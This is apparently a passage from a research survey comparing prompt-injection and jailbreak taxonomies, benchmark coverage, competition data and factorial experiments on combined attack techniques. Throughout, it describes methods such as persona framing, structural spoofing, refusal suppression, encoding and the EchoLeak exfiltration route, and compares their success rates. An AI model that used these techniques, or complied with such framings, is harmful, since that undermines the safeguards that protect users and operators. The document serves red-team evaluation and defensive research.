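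*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* divides an attack by function, much as exploit developers divide a buffer overflow. It has seven components:

- the carrier, which is the harmless-looking content around the attack;
- the delivery vector, by which the attack reaches the model;
- concealment from people, filters or the model's own safety training;
- the context-break, which makes the model treat what follows as a new instruction;
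- privilege escalation, which changes what the model is willing or able to do;
- the payload, which is the actual instruction;
- the return channel, through which the attacker gets the result.

If a job applicant hides white text on a white background in a CV, the CV is the carrier and the white text is the concealment. Dividing attacks this way works well for investigators reconstructing how an attack got in and how the data got out. It works less well for measuring jailbreak coverage. When someone types a jailbreak into a chat window, delivery is always direct and the answer comes back on the screen, so two of the seven components hardly vary. Personas, emotional appeals and long runs of example answers all fall under one component, privilege escalation. Some techniques fit two components. Meaningless strings found by an optimiser appear under both concealment and privilege escalation,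 and a switch of language can be concealment or a context-break.

### PIAtlas

PIAtlas (Damianakis and Psounis, October 2026) is the most fully specified attempt so far to divide attacks along a single axis. It classifies them by construction, meaning how the attacker builds the text once the request is fixed. The taxonomy leaves out the attacker's goal, how the text reaches the model, and how the attacker found it. A persona therefore counts as the same technique whether the attacker wants a password or a poem, and whether the text arrives in an email or a chat.

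The classes come from a simple account of six decisions a model makes before it acts on an instruction. Each decision depends on a different part of the text. An attacker can change any of these parts without changing the request, and each change defines a class.

| Decision | Part of the text | Class | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text | Legibility | Obfuscation | 8 | 28 |
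| Attribute it to a source | Apparent source | Structural spoofing | 5 | 14 |
| Recognise an instruction and rank it against others | The instruction itself | Instruction manipulation | 7 | 26 |
| Weigh the reasons for complying | Reason to comply | Social engineering | 7 | 32 |
| Judge the request in its situation | World or role | Scenario framing | 4 | 13 |
| Choose a form for the response | Form of the response | Output coercion | 3 | 18 |

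The taxonomy has 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. A single criterion separates the techniques within a class. For scenario framing, the criterion is which part of the situation the attacker replaces: who the model is, what system it runs as, what world it is in, or what activity it is engaged in. A new technique must be visible in the text and not already be covered by an existing technique. It must change the part of the jailbreak that its class covers while the request, the delivery and the search method stay the same. It must also act on the model itself, rather than only on a human reader or a separate filter. Sub-techniques are recognisable forms of a technique, such as a villain persona, that at least one public source documents. The list of 131 is not exhaustive.

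Damianakis and Psounis consider some technique lists closed at this level of detail, including those for scenario framing and output coercion. The lists for instruction manipulation and social engineering are open, since people keep finding new ways to persuade. A claim that all seven social engineering techniques were tested therefore applies only to the current version of the list.

The six decisions describe behaviour, and nobody has shown that a model makes them separately. Damianakis and Psounis support the division by writing one harmless request in six ways, changing a single part each time. This shows that an attacker can vary the parts independently, but not that a model resists one kind of persuasion and one kind of persona for different reasons. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that six is a heuristic number, and that merging social engineering with scenario framing would still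 make sense.

Their rules for changing the number are explicit. A new class must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It works through a mechanism that no existing class covers.
2. It cannot become a technique of an existing class without changing that mechanism.
3. It recurs in at least three independent public sources or incidents.
4. A distinct kind of defence targets it.

Two classes merge if models turn out to make both decisions as a single decision, or if every technique in one class fits into the other without a change of mechanism. The third and fourth conditions keep the list stable, which makes it easier to compare coverage from year to year, but the list is then slow to gain new classes. A new kind of attack that has appeared in only one incident and has no defence yet cannot get its own class, even though it may well be the attack a red team most needs to try.

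### Labelling a message step by step

PIAtlas assigns labels to spans, the shortest stretches of text that change one of the six parts. One attack can therefore have several labels. If two definitions seem to fit the same span, the label depends on which part the span changes. Only obfuscation can share a span with another class, because the words it rewrites may also have another function.

As an example, suppose a bookshop tells its assistant not to reveal how detective novels end. A customer sends a message that claims to come from the novel's editor, tells the assistant to play a gossiping librarian, declares the shop's rule void, puts the question of who did it in Morse code and forbids the assistant to apologise. The labeller goes through the classes in a fixed order:

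| Step | Test | Finding | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is anything encoded or disguised? | The question is in Morse code, so decode it before going on | Obfuscation: encoding |
| 2 | Does anything imitate the trusted format of the conversation? | No | None |
| 3 | Is there a hard constraint on the response? | The assistant may not apologise | Output coercion: refusal suppression |
| 4 | Does the model get a new role or world? | It is to play a librarian | Scenario framing: persona |
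| 5 | Does the text give a reason to comply? | The sender claims to be the editor | Social engineering: authority claim |
| 6 | Does the text manipulate the instruction itself? | It declares the shop's rule void | Instruction manipulation: override |

The message combines five techniques, each from a different class. Small changes would alter the labels. If the claim about the editor came in a fake system notice instead of ordinary prose, it would be structural spoofing. If the customer argued that a refusal would be unkind, instead of banning apologies, the third label would become social engineering. The persona is scenario framing because it is the model's role, while a role that the human claims, like the editor's, is social engineering.

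These rules settle many cases that would otherwise depend on taste, but not whether an attack belongs on the axis at all. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* treats text hidden by its colour as concealment, while PIAtlas treats it as delivery because the model still receives ordinary words. Under PIAtlas, a team's work on hidden text would therefore not count towards its coverage. For conversations that escalate over many turns, PIAtlas labels the words of each turn, often as social engineering, but leaves out the turn structure. A red team that uses PIAtlas needs to count delivery methods and turn structures separately, or it may report full coverage after testing only single messages.

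### The comparison with 44 earlier schemes

To check whether six classes are enough, Damianakis and Psounis collected the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes for prompt injections and jailbreaks. They found none that required a seventh class. They placed 779 (52%) in at least one of their six classes, and found that the other 709 divide attacks by something else, such as the goal or the channel.

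The comparison shows how little the field agrees. Nearly half of the published categories do not describe how an attacker builds the text. Among the 29 schemes the paper compares in most detail, only eight have a category that names structural spoofing, so a team could follow most of these schemes without testing a fake system message.

The mapping is much weaker evidence that the six classes are complete. The same two people defined the classes and did the mapping, and they used the existing literature as one guide when defining the classes, so a good fit with the published categories was to be expected. The 1,488 categories are also not independent observations, since most schemes have at least one entry each for personas and encodings.

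The mapping also required judgement. One earlier scheme defines its "superior model" category vaguely, so Damianakis and Psounis chose the closest match. They placed several categories from a Cisco framework by name alone because Cisco's report doesn't define them. They could also place a category outside the taxonomy. Most of these decisions look reasonable, but a category that fitted badly could always be stretched, split between classes or assigned to another axis, so it is hard to see what would have counted as a failure.

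Another difficulty is that every attack gets at least one label, because any injection that passes no other test counts as instruction manipulation. If somebody found a plain-looking sentence that worked for an unknown reason, the labeller could call it a plain command, and the taxonomy would show no gap.

Damianakis and Psounis call the comparison evidence rather than proof, and they describe the coverage of their classes as a hypothesis that new attacks could falsify. A harder test would be to freeze the classes and wait for new attacks. Outsiders would then sort those attacks, with "fits nowhere" as a permitted answer, though the test would still cover only attacks that somebody had found.

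### Which units can be counted

All this suggests, first, that units of coverage should lie on one axis. If a list contains both "persona" and "malware request", a prompt that uses a persona to request malware fills both entries, and the total depends on how the list mixes techniques with goals. Several axes are fine if they stay separate. Iyer and colleagues, for example, cross four targets with six techniques, so each cell of their table has a clear meaning.

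A unit should also be visible in the text, because otherwise outsiders cannot check a red team's claim from its logs. Causes such as competing objectives don't meet this requirement, and neither do categories based on how the attacker found the prompt. The families in *Guarding the Guardrails*, such as impersonation and persuasion, mostly meet it.

Labels also have to be repeatable, and finer units are harder to label consistently. In PIAtlas, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the attacks, and the first author labelled 300 of them without seeing its answers. The two agreed on the full set of classes for 87% of this sample but on the full set of techniques for only 56%. That is far better than the agreement between security vendors, though the comparison is a bit unfair because the first author had helped write the rules. No second person labelled the sample, so it is unknown how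 well two human teams would agree.

A team that writes its own attacks can more easily identify the technique in each one, because it knows which technique it meant to use. It should still check that the finished prompt contains that technique, particularly if a language model wrote the prompt, as in ASTRAL.

The last requirement, suitable granularity, is the hardest to meet. A red team that runs six attacks, each with a different sub-technique from a different PIAtlas class, can correctly report that it has covered 100% of classes (6 of 6), 18% of techniques (6 of 34) or 5% of sub-techniques (6 of 131).

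The level at which coverage is counted also changes how much each kind of attack adds to the total. A team that tries every listed form of social engineering and nothing else covers 17% of the classes and 24% of the sub-techniques. A team that does the same for scenario framing also covers 17% of the classes, but only 10% of the sub-techniques. Counting by sub-technique therefore gives social engineering about two and a half times the weight of scenario framing. It gets this weight because Damianakis and Psounis list more forms of it, regardless of how dangerous those forms are.

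Splitting or merging individual entries has the same effect. Suppose a team has tried a of the n units on its list. If it splits one of the tried units into m narrower ones, of which its existing tests include s, its coverage becomes

(a − 1 + s) / (n − 1 + m).

The score is higher after the split whenever (s − 1)/(m − 1) is greater than a/n. So splitting a unit raises the score if the team covered that unit more thoroughly than the list as a whole. Suppose a team has tried five of ten techniques, including encoding, for which it used four different codes.

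| Treatment of the same tests | Tried | Listed | Exercised coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Encoding split into the four codes used | 8 | 13 | 62% |
| Encoding split into twelve codes, including those four | 8 | 21 | 38% |
| An untried technique, persuasion, split into seven | 5 | 16 | 31% |
| Three untried techniques merged into one | 5 | 8 | 63% |

The team can double its score, from 31% to 63%, without sending another prompt. A red team that writes its own list will probably inflate its score even if it doesn't mean to, because people tend to make fine distinctions in the areas they know well, which are also the areas they test most. Settling the list before testing begins prevents the worst of this inflation, and publishing the individual tests lets others recalculate the score with a different list.

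Splitting has no natural stopping point. A sensible working rule is to group two forms together if a model that resists one nearly always resists the other and training against one also protects against the other. By that rule, four codes might count as one unit for a model that reads them all fluently and as four for a model that reads only some. The right list may therefore differ between models, and a team can find out only by measuring how the techniques perform.

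## What labelled attack collections show about benchmarks and attackers

A list of techniques doesn't show which ones attackers use or which ones benchmarks test. Several groups have tried to find out by labelling attacks from research papers, benchmarks, competitions and security incidents. The labels show fairly clearly what the standard benchmarks leave out. They are much weaker evidence of which techniques or combinations work best.

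### What the standard benchmarks leave out

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, compared public benchmarks with the research literature. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract every named attack that works on a deployed model from 932 papers in a database of attacks on language models. They merged duplicates into 2,521 groups of attacks and sorted nearly all of these into a taxonomy with 507 leaves, its narrowest categories. Attacks from the papers fall into 401 of these leaves. The team added the other 106 from the security literature and its own reasoning about possible threats.

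Duplicates were a serious problem because researchers often give the same attack different names. GCG, an optimiser that finds meaningless strings to append to a request, has 29 names across 376 papers. Some leaves are much broader than others. Sixty leaves each hold at least ten distinct techniques, and the leaf for subtly altered images holds 126.

Each leaf belongs to one cell of a matrix with four targets and six kinds of technique. The techniques differ in the defence they bypass. For example, obfuscation bypasses input filters, persuasion bypasses safety training, and cross-modal attacks bypass text-only safeguards. The table gives the number of leaves in each cell and the main benchmarks that test it. HarmBench runs 18 jailbreak methods, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant instructions in the data an AI agent reads.

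| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | 78, HarmBench (partial) | 108, HarmBench | 125, HarmBench | 53, HarmBench (partial) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacking of tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45, InjecAgent and AgentDojo | 0 |
| Theft of information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0, InjecAgent and AgentDojo | 13 |
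| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The three main benchmarks (HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo) cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%. Without the two partial cells, coverage is 17%. Three more jailbreak benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) add no new cells. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, and HarmBench shares none with either, so Iyer and colleagues are wrong to write that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common.

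The 25% figure makes the gap look larger than it is for jailbreaks. Half of the 18 untested cells concern either service disruption, such as tricking a model into running up large computing bills, or attacks on a model's internals, which most jailbreakers cannot reach. HarmBench tests four of the six cells in the row for forbidden content.

The figure also depends heavily on whether one counts cells or leaves, since the six covered cells contain about 80% of the leaves. Iyer and colleagues reply that the number of leaves in a cell reflects how much researchers have studied it and is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. That is fair, but counting cells doesn't measure danger any better, because it gives a cell with one leaf the same weight as a cell with 125.

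The matrix also handles composite attacks poorly. Each leaf gets a single cell, and only one of the 316 jailbreaking leaves is for hybrid and composite attacks. The cell for attacks such as a planted email that gets a model to write bomb-making instructions is empty. Iyer and colleagues explain this by noting that such an attack has to beat two defences at once.

Human reviewers checked 200 of the model's classifications and judged 92% correct (95% confidence interval: 87% to 95%). When two experts independently labelled 115 attacks, they chose the same cell for 86% and the same leaf for 70%. Iyer and colleagues placed the benchmarks in the matrix by hand and point out that the model's errors therefore do not affect the audit.

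The two procedures sometimes disagree, though. Two benchmarks test for stealing information through indirect injection, but the taxonomy has no leaf for it, which Iyer and colleagues call a gap in the literature. An empty cell may therefore reflect the sorting rules more than a lack of attacks.

About 18% of the 6,366 mentions of attacks came from papers that presented the attack as new. Iyer and colleagues call this an apparent rate because the extraction tended to miss obscure attacks. The rate also falls whenever another paper cites a known attack such as GCG. Up to 45% of the distinct attacks were new, so the 18% is hard to use as a sign of how complete the taxonomy is.

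Damianakis and Psounis worked from the text of individual attacks instead. They merged twenty public collections into a corpus of 444,498 distinct attack instructions, about 94% of them from competitions. They then labelled 8,663 of the instructions with the six classes of PIAtlas. Of the labelled instructions, 4,663 are curated templates (reusable attack texts with the request left blank) from thirteen benchmarks, and the other 4,000 come from one competition.

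By this measure, the agent benchmarks commonly used to evaluate defences test two to four of the six classes. InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB) consist almost entirely of instruction manipulation and structural spoofing. AgentDojo and the newer AgentDyn add social engineering and a little obfuscation. None of the four has a template with scenario framing, the class that includes personas, so a good score is no evidence that a defence can handle personas.

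Even a covered class may have had very little testing. Damianakis and Psounis count a class as covered if at least 5% of a benchmark's templates use it, and AgentDojo reaches that threshold for obfuscation with three of its 36 templates.

### Attackers who faced live defences

Benchmark designers choose their templates in advance, whereas a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a public competition built to capture this adaptation. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant that ran on one of two small models, Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini. They won a level if the assistant read their email and then sent a message its user had not asked for, with the right recipient and content.

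Most levels also had a detector that the email had to evade. One detector was a text classifier, another used the model's internal activations, and a third was a language model judge. Some levels instead used spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and the hardest levels combined all of these defences. Participants knew how the defences worked, and after each attempt they learned which steps had succeeded. They did not know the system prompt or the exact name of the email tool. Over two phases, 839 people made 461,640 submissions, with 208,095 distinct prompts.

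The 4,000 competition templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled come from the first phase. They look very different from the benchmarks:

| Percentage of templates with each class | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | All curated templates | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Structural spoofing | 20 | 94 | 35 | 76 |
| Obfuscation | 0 | 8 | 5 | 69 |
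| Social engineering | 0 | 89 | 29 | 67 |
| Scenario framing | 0 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Output coercion | 1 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

Labelling errors explain little of the difference between the competition and the benchmarks. Correcting for them using the hand-labelled sample lowers the share of obfuscation in the competition from 69% to 63% and that of social engineering from 67% to 59%, but both remain far above their shares in the benchmarks.

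Sampling is a bigger worry because only 292 teams took part in the first phase. Many of the 4,000 templates are probably variants by the same people, and a few prolific teams could shift the percentages a lot. The sample also contains too many submissions that triggered the email tool. The competition data include an anonymous identifier for each team, so somebody could recount by team to check whether the pattern holds.

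The competition differed from the benchmarks in its target model as well as its live defences. Phi-3 is an open model with a public conversation format, and the top teams often copied the special markers that open a new user turn. Some of the structural spoofing may therefore reflect this particular target. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that their comparison pools all the levels and defences and covers only one competition, and they want others to repeat it with different adaptive attackers.

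Some evidence suggests that the difference matters in practice. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the competition's attacks on other models without adapting them. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, had an ASR below 5% on existing benchmarks such as AgentDojo but 32% on the competition's attacks. GPT-5's ASR was at most 0.2% on existing agent benchmarks and 23% on the competition's attacks. The tests also differ in their tasks and wording, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the missing classes alone. But it shows that resistance to a fixed set of templates was a poor guide to resistance to attacks that people had refined against a defence.

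### How many techniques attacks combine

The median curated template uses two PIAtlas classes and three techniques. About 77% of curated templates use one or two classes, and none uses more than five. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers usually combine several techniques from only a few classes.

That conclusion depends a lot on one benchmark. ASB supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 curated templates. It makes them by putting 400 tool names into five wrappers, and all 2,000 use only one or two classes. Without ASB, the share of templates that use one or two classes drops to about 59%.

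The labelling rules have the opposite effect. Even a bare command counts as instruction manipulation, so a template labelled with two classes may be a plain request with one trick added, which most people would hardly call a combination.

Attackers in the competition had to get past a detector and also persuade a model, and they typically combined at least three classes. Only 23% of templates used one or two. A red team that bases its idea of a normal attack on benchmarks would therefore underestimate how many techniques a determined attacker combines.

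Attacks on real products look even simpler. Damianakis and Psounis labelled thirteen attacks that security researchers disclosed between 2024 and 2026. None used more than three classes, and four used only instruction manipulation in their basic form. Structural spoofing appeared in five. Obfuscation, which was so common in the competition, appeared in one, or two counting a documented variant.

Many of these attacks succeeded largely because of how they were delivered, which PIAtlas leaves out. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, used an email whose instructions addressed the human recipient and looked like routine steps, so an injection classifier missed them. Copilot then retrieved the email on its own, and the stolen data left through an image link that the system allowed.

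The thirteen incidents are good evidence that one to three classes can be enough to break a deployed product's safeguards. They don't show that larger combinations are useless, because a researcher who wants to report a vulnerability can stop as soon as an attack works. The set is also small and skewed towards systems connected to tools. Damianakis and Psounis explicitly reject using it as a reason to drop the rarer classes from benchmarks.

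For jailbreaks, the best count of combinations comes from a challenge in *Guarding the Guardrails*. Forty-eight master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. The nine tasks included eliciting biased or dangerous answers and extracting a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with about three attack messages each. The researchers labelled these by hand using a taxonomy of seven technique families.

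Most conversations had more than one label. Among those that used any technique, the family counts add up to nearly two per conversation. People with two hours and no special equipment thus routinely combined techniques, and a test suite that tries each technique only by itself doesn't resemble what they did.

### Common techniques and successful ones

Because the researchers recorded every outcome, the Sapienza data also show how poorly popularity tracks success. The students succeeded in 185 conversations, or 14%. A conversation can count towards several families:

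| Family of technique | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals, such as a ban on refusing | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| "Data poisoning", such as slow escalation or false premises | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
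| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Ready-made trigger strings from earlier research | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

The students used impersonation and fiction in about half of all conversations, but ready-made trigger strings had the highest success rate even though the students used them least. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of the seven families, although obfuscation appears in more than two thirds of the LLMail-Inject templates. A technique's value depends on the system it targets. The LLMail-Inject attackers had to evade detectors, while the students attacked a chat model directly, and a model with 7 billion parameters may not read codes well enough to answer them.

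The differences between families are still weak evidence about the techniques themselves, because the students chose what to try and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. One task, which asked students to get around an arbitrary restriction in the system prompt, had a success rate of 48%. Any technique that students used mostly on that task would look effective.

Judging by the challenge's figures, adding objective juxtaposition to prefix injection did not raise the success rate. Prefix injection puts words at the start of the prompt or dictates how the answer must begin, and objective juxtaposition mixes a legitimate goal with a harmful one. *Guarding the Guardrails* describes the pair as the most effective combination of techniques, and it worked in six of 20 conversations, or 30%. Prefix injection succeeded in 31% of all the combined attacks that included it. For those without objective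 juxtaposition, the remaining figures imply 13 successes in about 41 conversations, or 32%.

With only 20 conversations, the true success rate of the pair could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%, so pairing may either raise or lower the success rate. The "Do Anything Now" prompts, also composites, succeeded in seven of 22 conversations, which leaves similar uncertainty.

A technique can also be common for reasons other than how well it works on the model. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, 4% of the about 180,000 emails that detectors missed got the assistant to call the email tool, compared with 19% of the about 183,000 they caught. Disguising an attack well enough to evade a detector apparently made it less likely to work on the model. Attackers may therefore use obfuscation heavily because it gets past filters, rather than because models are especially vulnerable to it.

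Raw success rates in a competition also depend on where people spend their time. Teams often refined an attack on one level and then copied it to others, where it worked almost at once. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the share of teams attempting a level that eventually solved it. In one setting with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams beat the text classifier, 32% beat the language-model judge and 17% beat all the defences combined. They report that the ranking of the defences stays similar among teams that solved several levels and when they rerun the detectors on the collected attacks. Red teams could similarly count how many people got each technique to work instead of how many prompts succeeded.

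### Why a missing combination proves little

Each of these collections is a selected sample of attacks. Research papers mostly describe attacks that worked, benchmark templates reflect their designers' ideas, and an incident enters the record only if somebody finds and discloses it. Competition logs are better because they also include failed attacks. In the two competitions whose outcomes Damianakis and Psounis could compile, about 2% of distinct submissions succeeded.

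Iyer and colleagues argue that any bias in their database would strengthen their findings, because too many papers on popular attacks would mean that rare kinds are even less studied than they report. This seems backwards, because if the database overrepresents popular attacks, rare ones must make up a larger share of the full literature than of the database. When they checked the database against an independent survey, it contained only eight of the 26 relevant papers that the survey cites. The taxonomy still had a place for every technique in the missing 18, so it probably covers the literature better than the counts represent it. The benchmark audit doesn't depend on the counts.

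A cell or class can also count as covered after very little work. HarmBench gets partial credit for cross-modal jailbreaks with two methods. A fair test can take many attempts. In LLMail-Inject, teams that eventually beat the text classifier averaged 89 failed submissions before their first success on a level, and those that beat the language-model judge averaged 506. A tester who tried each technique once would almost certainly have recorded them all as failures.

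Damianakis and Psounis recommend that benchmarks report the share of their templates in each class, include several distinct templates for every class, and add a set of attacks from adaptive attackers. This would show where coverage is thinnest.

Rare combinations are the hardest to interpret because their rarity may reflect how rare each part is rather than any weakness in the combination. Scenario framing, which includes personas, and output coercion, which includes bans on refusing, occur together in only 75 of the 4,663 curated templates. But scenario framing appears in just 13.6% of the templates and output coercion in 8.4%. If designers had combined them at random, about 53 templates would contain both, which is fewer than the actual 75.

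Common combinations can mislead in the same way. Social engineering and scenario framing occur together in 482 templates, against about 187 expected by chance. This is weak evidence that the two work well together, because most of the excess comes from how one group wrote its benchmark. BrowseSafe, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents, uses social engineering in 82% of its 1,079 templates and scenario framing in 51%, so it would contain about 450 templates with both even if they were combined at random.

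Damianakis and Psounis nevertheless describe the classes that occur together as "a small, enumerable menu" from which a red team could choose. As a list of what people have already tried, it's a sensible place to start, but it isn't that small. Six classes can form 63 sets, and 41 occur at least once in the curated templates. Some of the other 22 may be missing because attackers tried them and they failed, and others because nobody wrote one. A red team can't tell which from the templates alone, so it has to run the missing combinations to find out.

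## Controlled experiments on combined techniques

A red team that tests a new combination of techniques learns little unless it also tests each technique alone. If a persona plus a cipher succeeds on 40% of requests, the persona alone might have succeeded on those same requests. To find out, an experimenter keeps the requests, the wording and the judge fixed, and tests every combination of the techniques, including each one alone and none at all.

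### Main effects and interactions

Take two techniques, A and B. Let Y₀₀ be the success rate of the plain request, Y₁₀ the rate with A alone, Y₀₁ with B alone and Y₁₁ with both. The main effect of A is the average change from adding it, once without B and once with B:

main effect of A = ½ [(Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁)].

The pairwise interaction is whatever the two achieve together beyond the sum of their separate effects:

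I_AB = (Y₁₁ − Y₀₀) − (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) − (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀.

Suppose a plain request succeeds 1% of the time, adding either a persona or a cipher raises this to 2%, and adding both raises it to 40%. The interaction is 40 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 37 percentage points. The persona adds 1 point without the cipher and 38 points with it, so its main effect is the average, ½ (1 + 38) = 19.5 points. A technique can therefore have a large main effect and still be nearly useless alone, so the marginal lifts in FAR.AI's test of deployed models don't necessarily show how well each technique works by itself.

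A third technique, C, may change how A and B interact. The three-way interaction is the size of that change:

I_ABC = (I_AB with C present) − (I_AB with C absent).

Measuring it takes all eight combinations of the three techniques.

### Percentage points or log-odds

Whether two techniques interact also depends on the scale. Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so equal pushes produce unequal changes in percentage points. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no floor or ceiling. On that scale, two techniques don't interact if each multiplies the odds of success by the same factor whether or not the other is present. The answers can differ a lot:

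| Invented target | Plain | Persona | Cipher | Both | Interaction in points | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1% | 2% | 2% | 40% | +37 | +2.8 |
| Model Y | 1% | 10% | 10% | 55% | +36 | 0 |
| Model Z | 50% | 80% | 80% | 94% | −16 | 0 |

On Model Y, the persona and the cipher each raise the odds from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11. Together they raise the odds by a factor of 121, to 121:99, or 55%. Adding the separate effects in log-odds predicts this result, so the combination isn't emergent, even though its interaction in percentage points is almost as large as Model X's. The same calculation predicts only 4% for Model X.

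Percentage points are the better measure of harm because they reflect how many requests the jailbreak succeeded on. Log-odds are usually better for judging whether a composite had an effect that couldn't be predicted from its parts.

In practice, a red team may not be able to tell Model X from Model Y. If the persona's true success rate is 10% and the team tries it on 20 requests, there is a 12% chance that the team sees no successes. Two techniques that "fail alone and succeed together" may therefore just be weak techniques that the team tested too few times. Using log-odds doesn't solve this problem, because the log-odds of an observed rate of zero are minus infinity.

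### A harmless experiment with three factors

An experiment on ordinary coding prompts illustrates how easy it is to mislabel interactions. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) varied the output format, persona and urgency of a request, with three levels each. They ran all 27 combinations on 164 programming problems with five OpenAI models. For each combination of three constraints, they added the separate effects and compared the total with the actual score.

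They call the gap a three-way interaction, but it is really the sum of every interaction present:

Y₁₁₁ − (Y₀₀₀ + separate effects) = I_AB + I_AC + I_BC + I_ABC,

where each pairwise term is the one measured without the third factor. The gap could come entirely from pairs.

On GPT-4o-mini, the largest gap was 12.2 points. Based on the constraints' separate effects, 85.4% of solutions should have passed, but only 73.2% did. Jadhav and colleagues describe this as degradation, but the model scored 73.8% with no constraints. The constraints mostly helped when used alone, and the combination lost those gains.

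All eight triple combinations fell short of their additive predictions on GPT-4o-mini, by 7.6 points on average. On GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, they slightly exceeded their predictions on average. A fifth model, o3-mini, had a baseline of 59.8% and gained 20 to 30 points from each factor, so the additive prediction would have been at least about 120%, above the 100% maximum. Jadhav and colleagues left it out of the interaction analysis. An interaction measured on one model may therefore not appear on another, even when both come from the same company.

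### Roleplay in three parts

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) divided a roleplay jailbreak prompt into a persona, a scenario that frames the request, and a suffix that sets the task, the rules and the form of the answer. They wrote four such prompts, or wrappers: an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a red-team exercise and a historical case study. They tested all eight combinations of including or omitting each part, without changing the wording or order of the parts that remained.

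The targets were four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Each received 457 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Every harmful request was paired with a benign one that had the same topic and form. Language models judged whether each answer was a refusal, harmful compliance (concrete help towards a harmful goal) or something else.

The published rates for all eight combinations average over three of the models, without Qwen3:

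| Parts present | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Used alone, the persona raises harmful compliance by 3.7 points, the scenario by 5.4 and the suffix by 12.5. But the scenario adds 39.4 points when the suffix is already present, and the suffix adds 46.5 when the scenario is already present. The persona's main effect, averaged over the four combinations of scenario and suffix (each present or absent), is about 18 points.

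With Qwen3 included, the interaction between scenario and suffix is +35.0 points without the persona and −9.2 points with it, so the three-way interaction is about −44 points. Adding the persona to the scenario and suffix still raises harmful compliance by 12.4 points, so the negative interaction doesn't mean that the persona protects the model. With the persona present, either the scenario or the suffix alone is enough to get harmful help about half the time, which leaves less room for a further increase when they are combined.

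The negative figure is probably partly a ceiling effect. The three-model table gives an interaction of only −3.5 points with the persona, which implies about −26 for Qwen3 alone. With the full wrapper, Qwen3 complied harmfully with 97% of the AdvBench requests and 86% of the HarmBench ones, so its compliance rate had little room to rise.

Converting the table's averages to log-odds gives only a rough check, because the log-odds of an average over several models and wrappers differ from the average of the individual log-odds.

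| Scenario–suffix interaction, three models | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, in points | +34.0 | −3.5 |
| Harmful compliance, in log-odds | +1.29 | −0.19 |
| Any answer except a refusal, in points | +26.9 | −13.8 |
| Any answer except a refusal, in log-odds | +1.08 | +0.50 |

The scenario and suffix reinforce each other by every measure when the persona is absent, but when it is present, whether they reinforce or weaken each other depends on the scale and on what counts as success.

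### How firm the interactions are

Chowdhury and colleagues give two kinds of uncertainty, and these say very different things:

| Scenario–suffix interaction, four models, in points | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | +35.0 | −9.2 |
| 95% interval from resampling the requests | 32.9 to 37.0 | −11.4 to −6.9 |
| Bounds if any "other" label may be wrong | 11.4 to 51.8 | −41.8 to 12.4 |
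| Bounds if any "other" or uncertain label may be wrong | −10.2 to 64.4 | −76.3 to 53.5 |

The sample is large enough, but the judges marked 9,302 of the 58,496 answers as uncertain, including 8,001 they had counted as harmful compliance. If every uncertain label could change, either interaction could be positive or negative.

These bounds describe the worst case, in which every doubtful label is wrong in the direction that moves the result furthest, which is unlikely. The positive interaction without the persona is probably real, especially since it also appears in the refusal rates. The sign of the interaction when the persona is present is much less certain.

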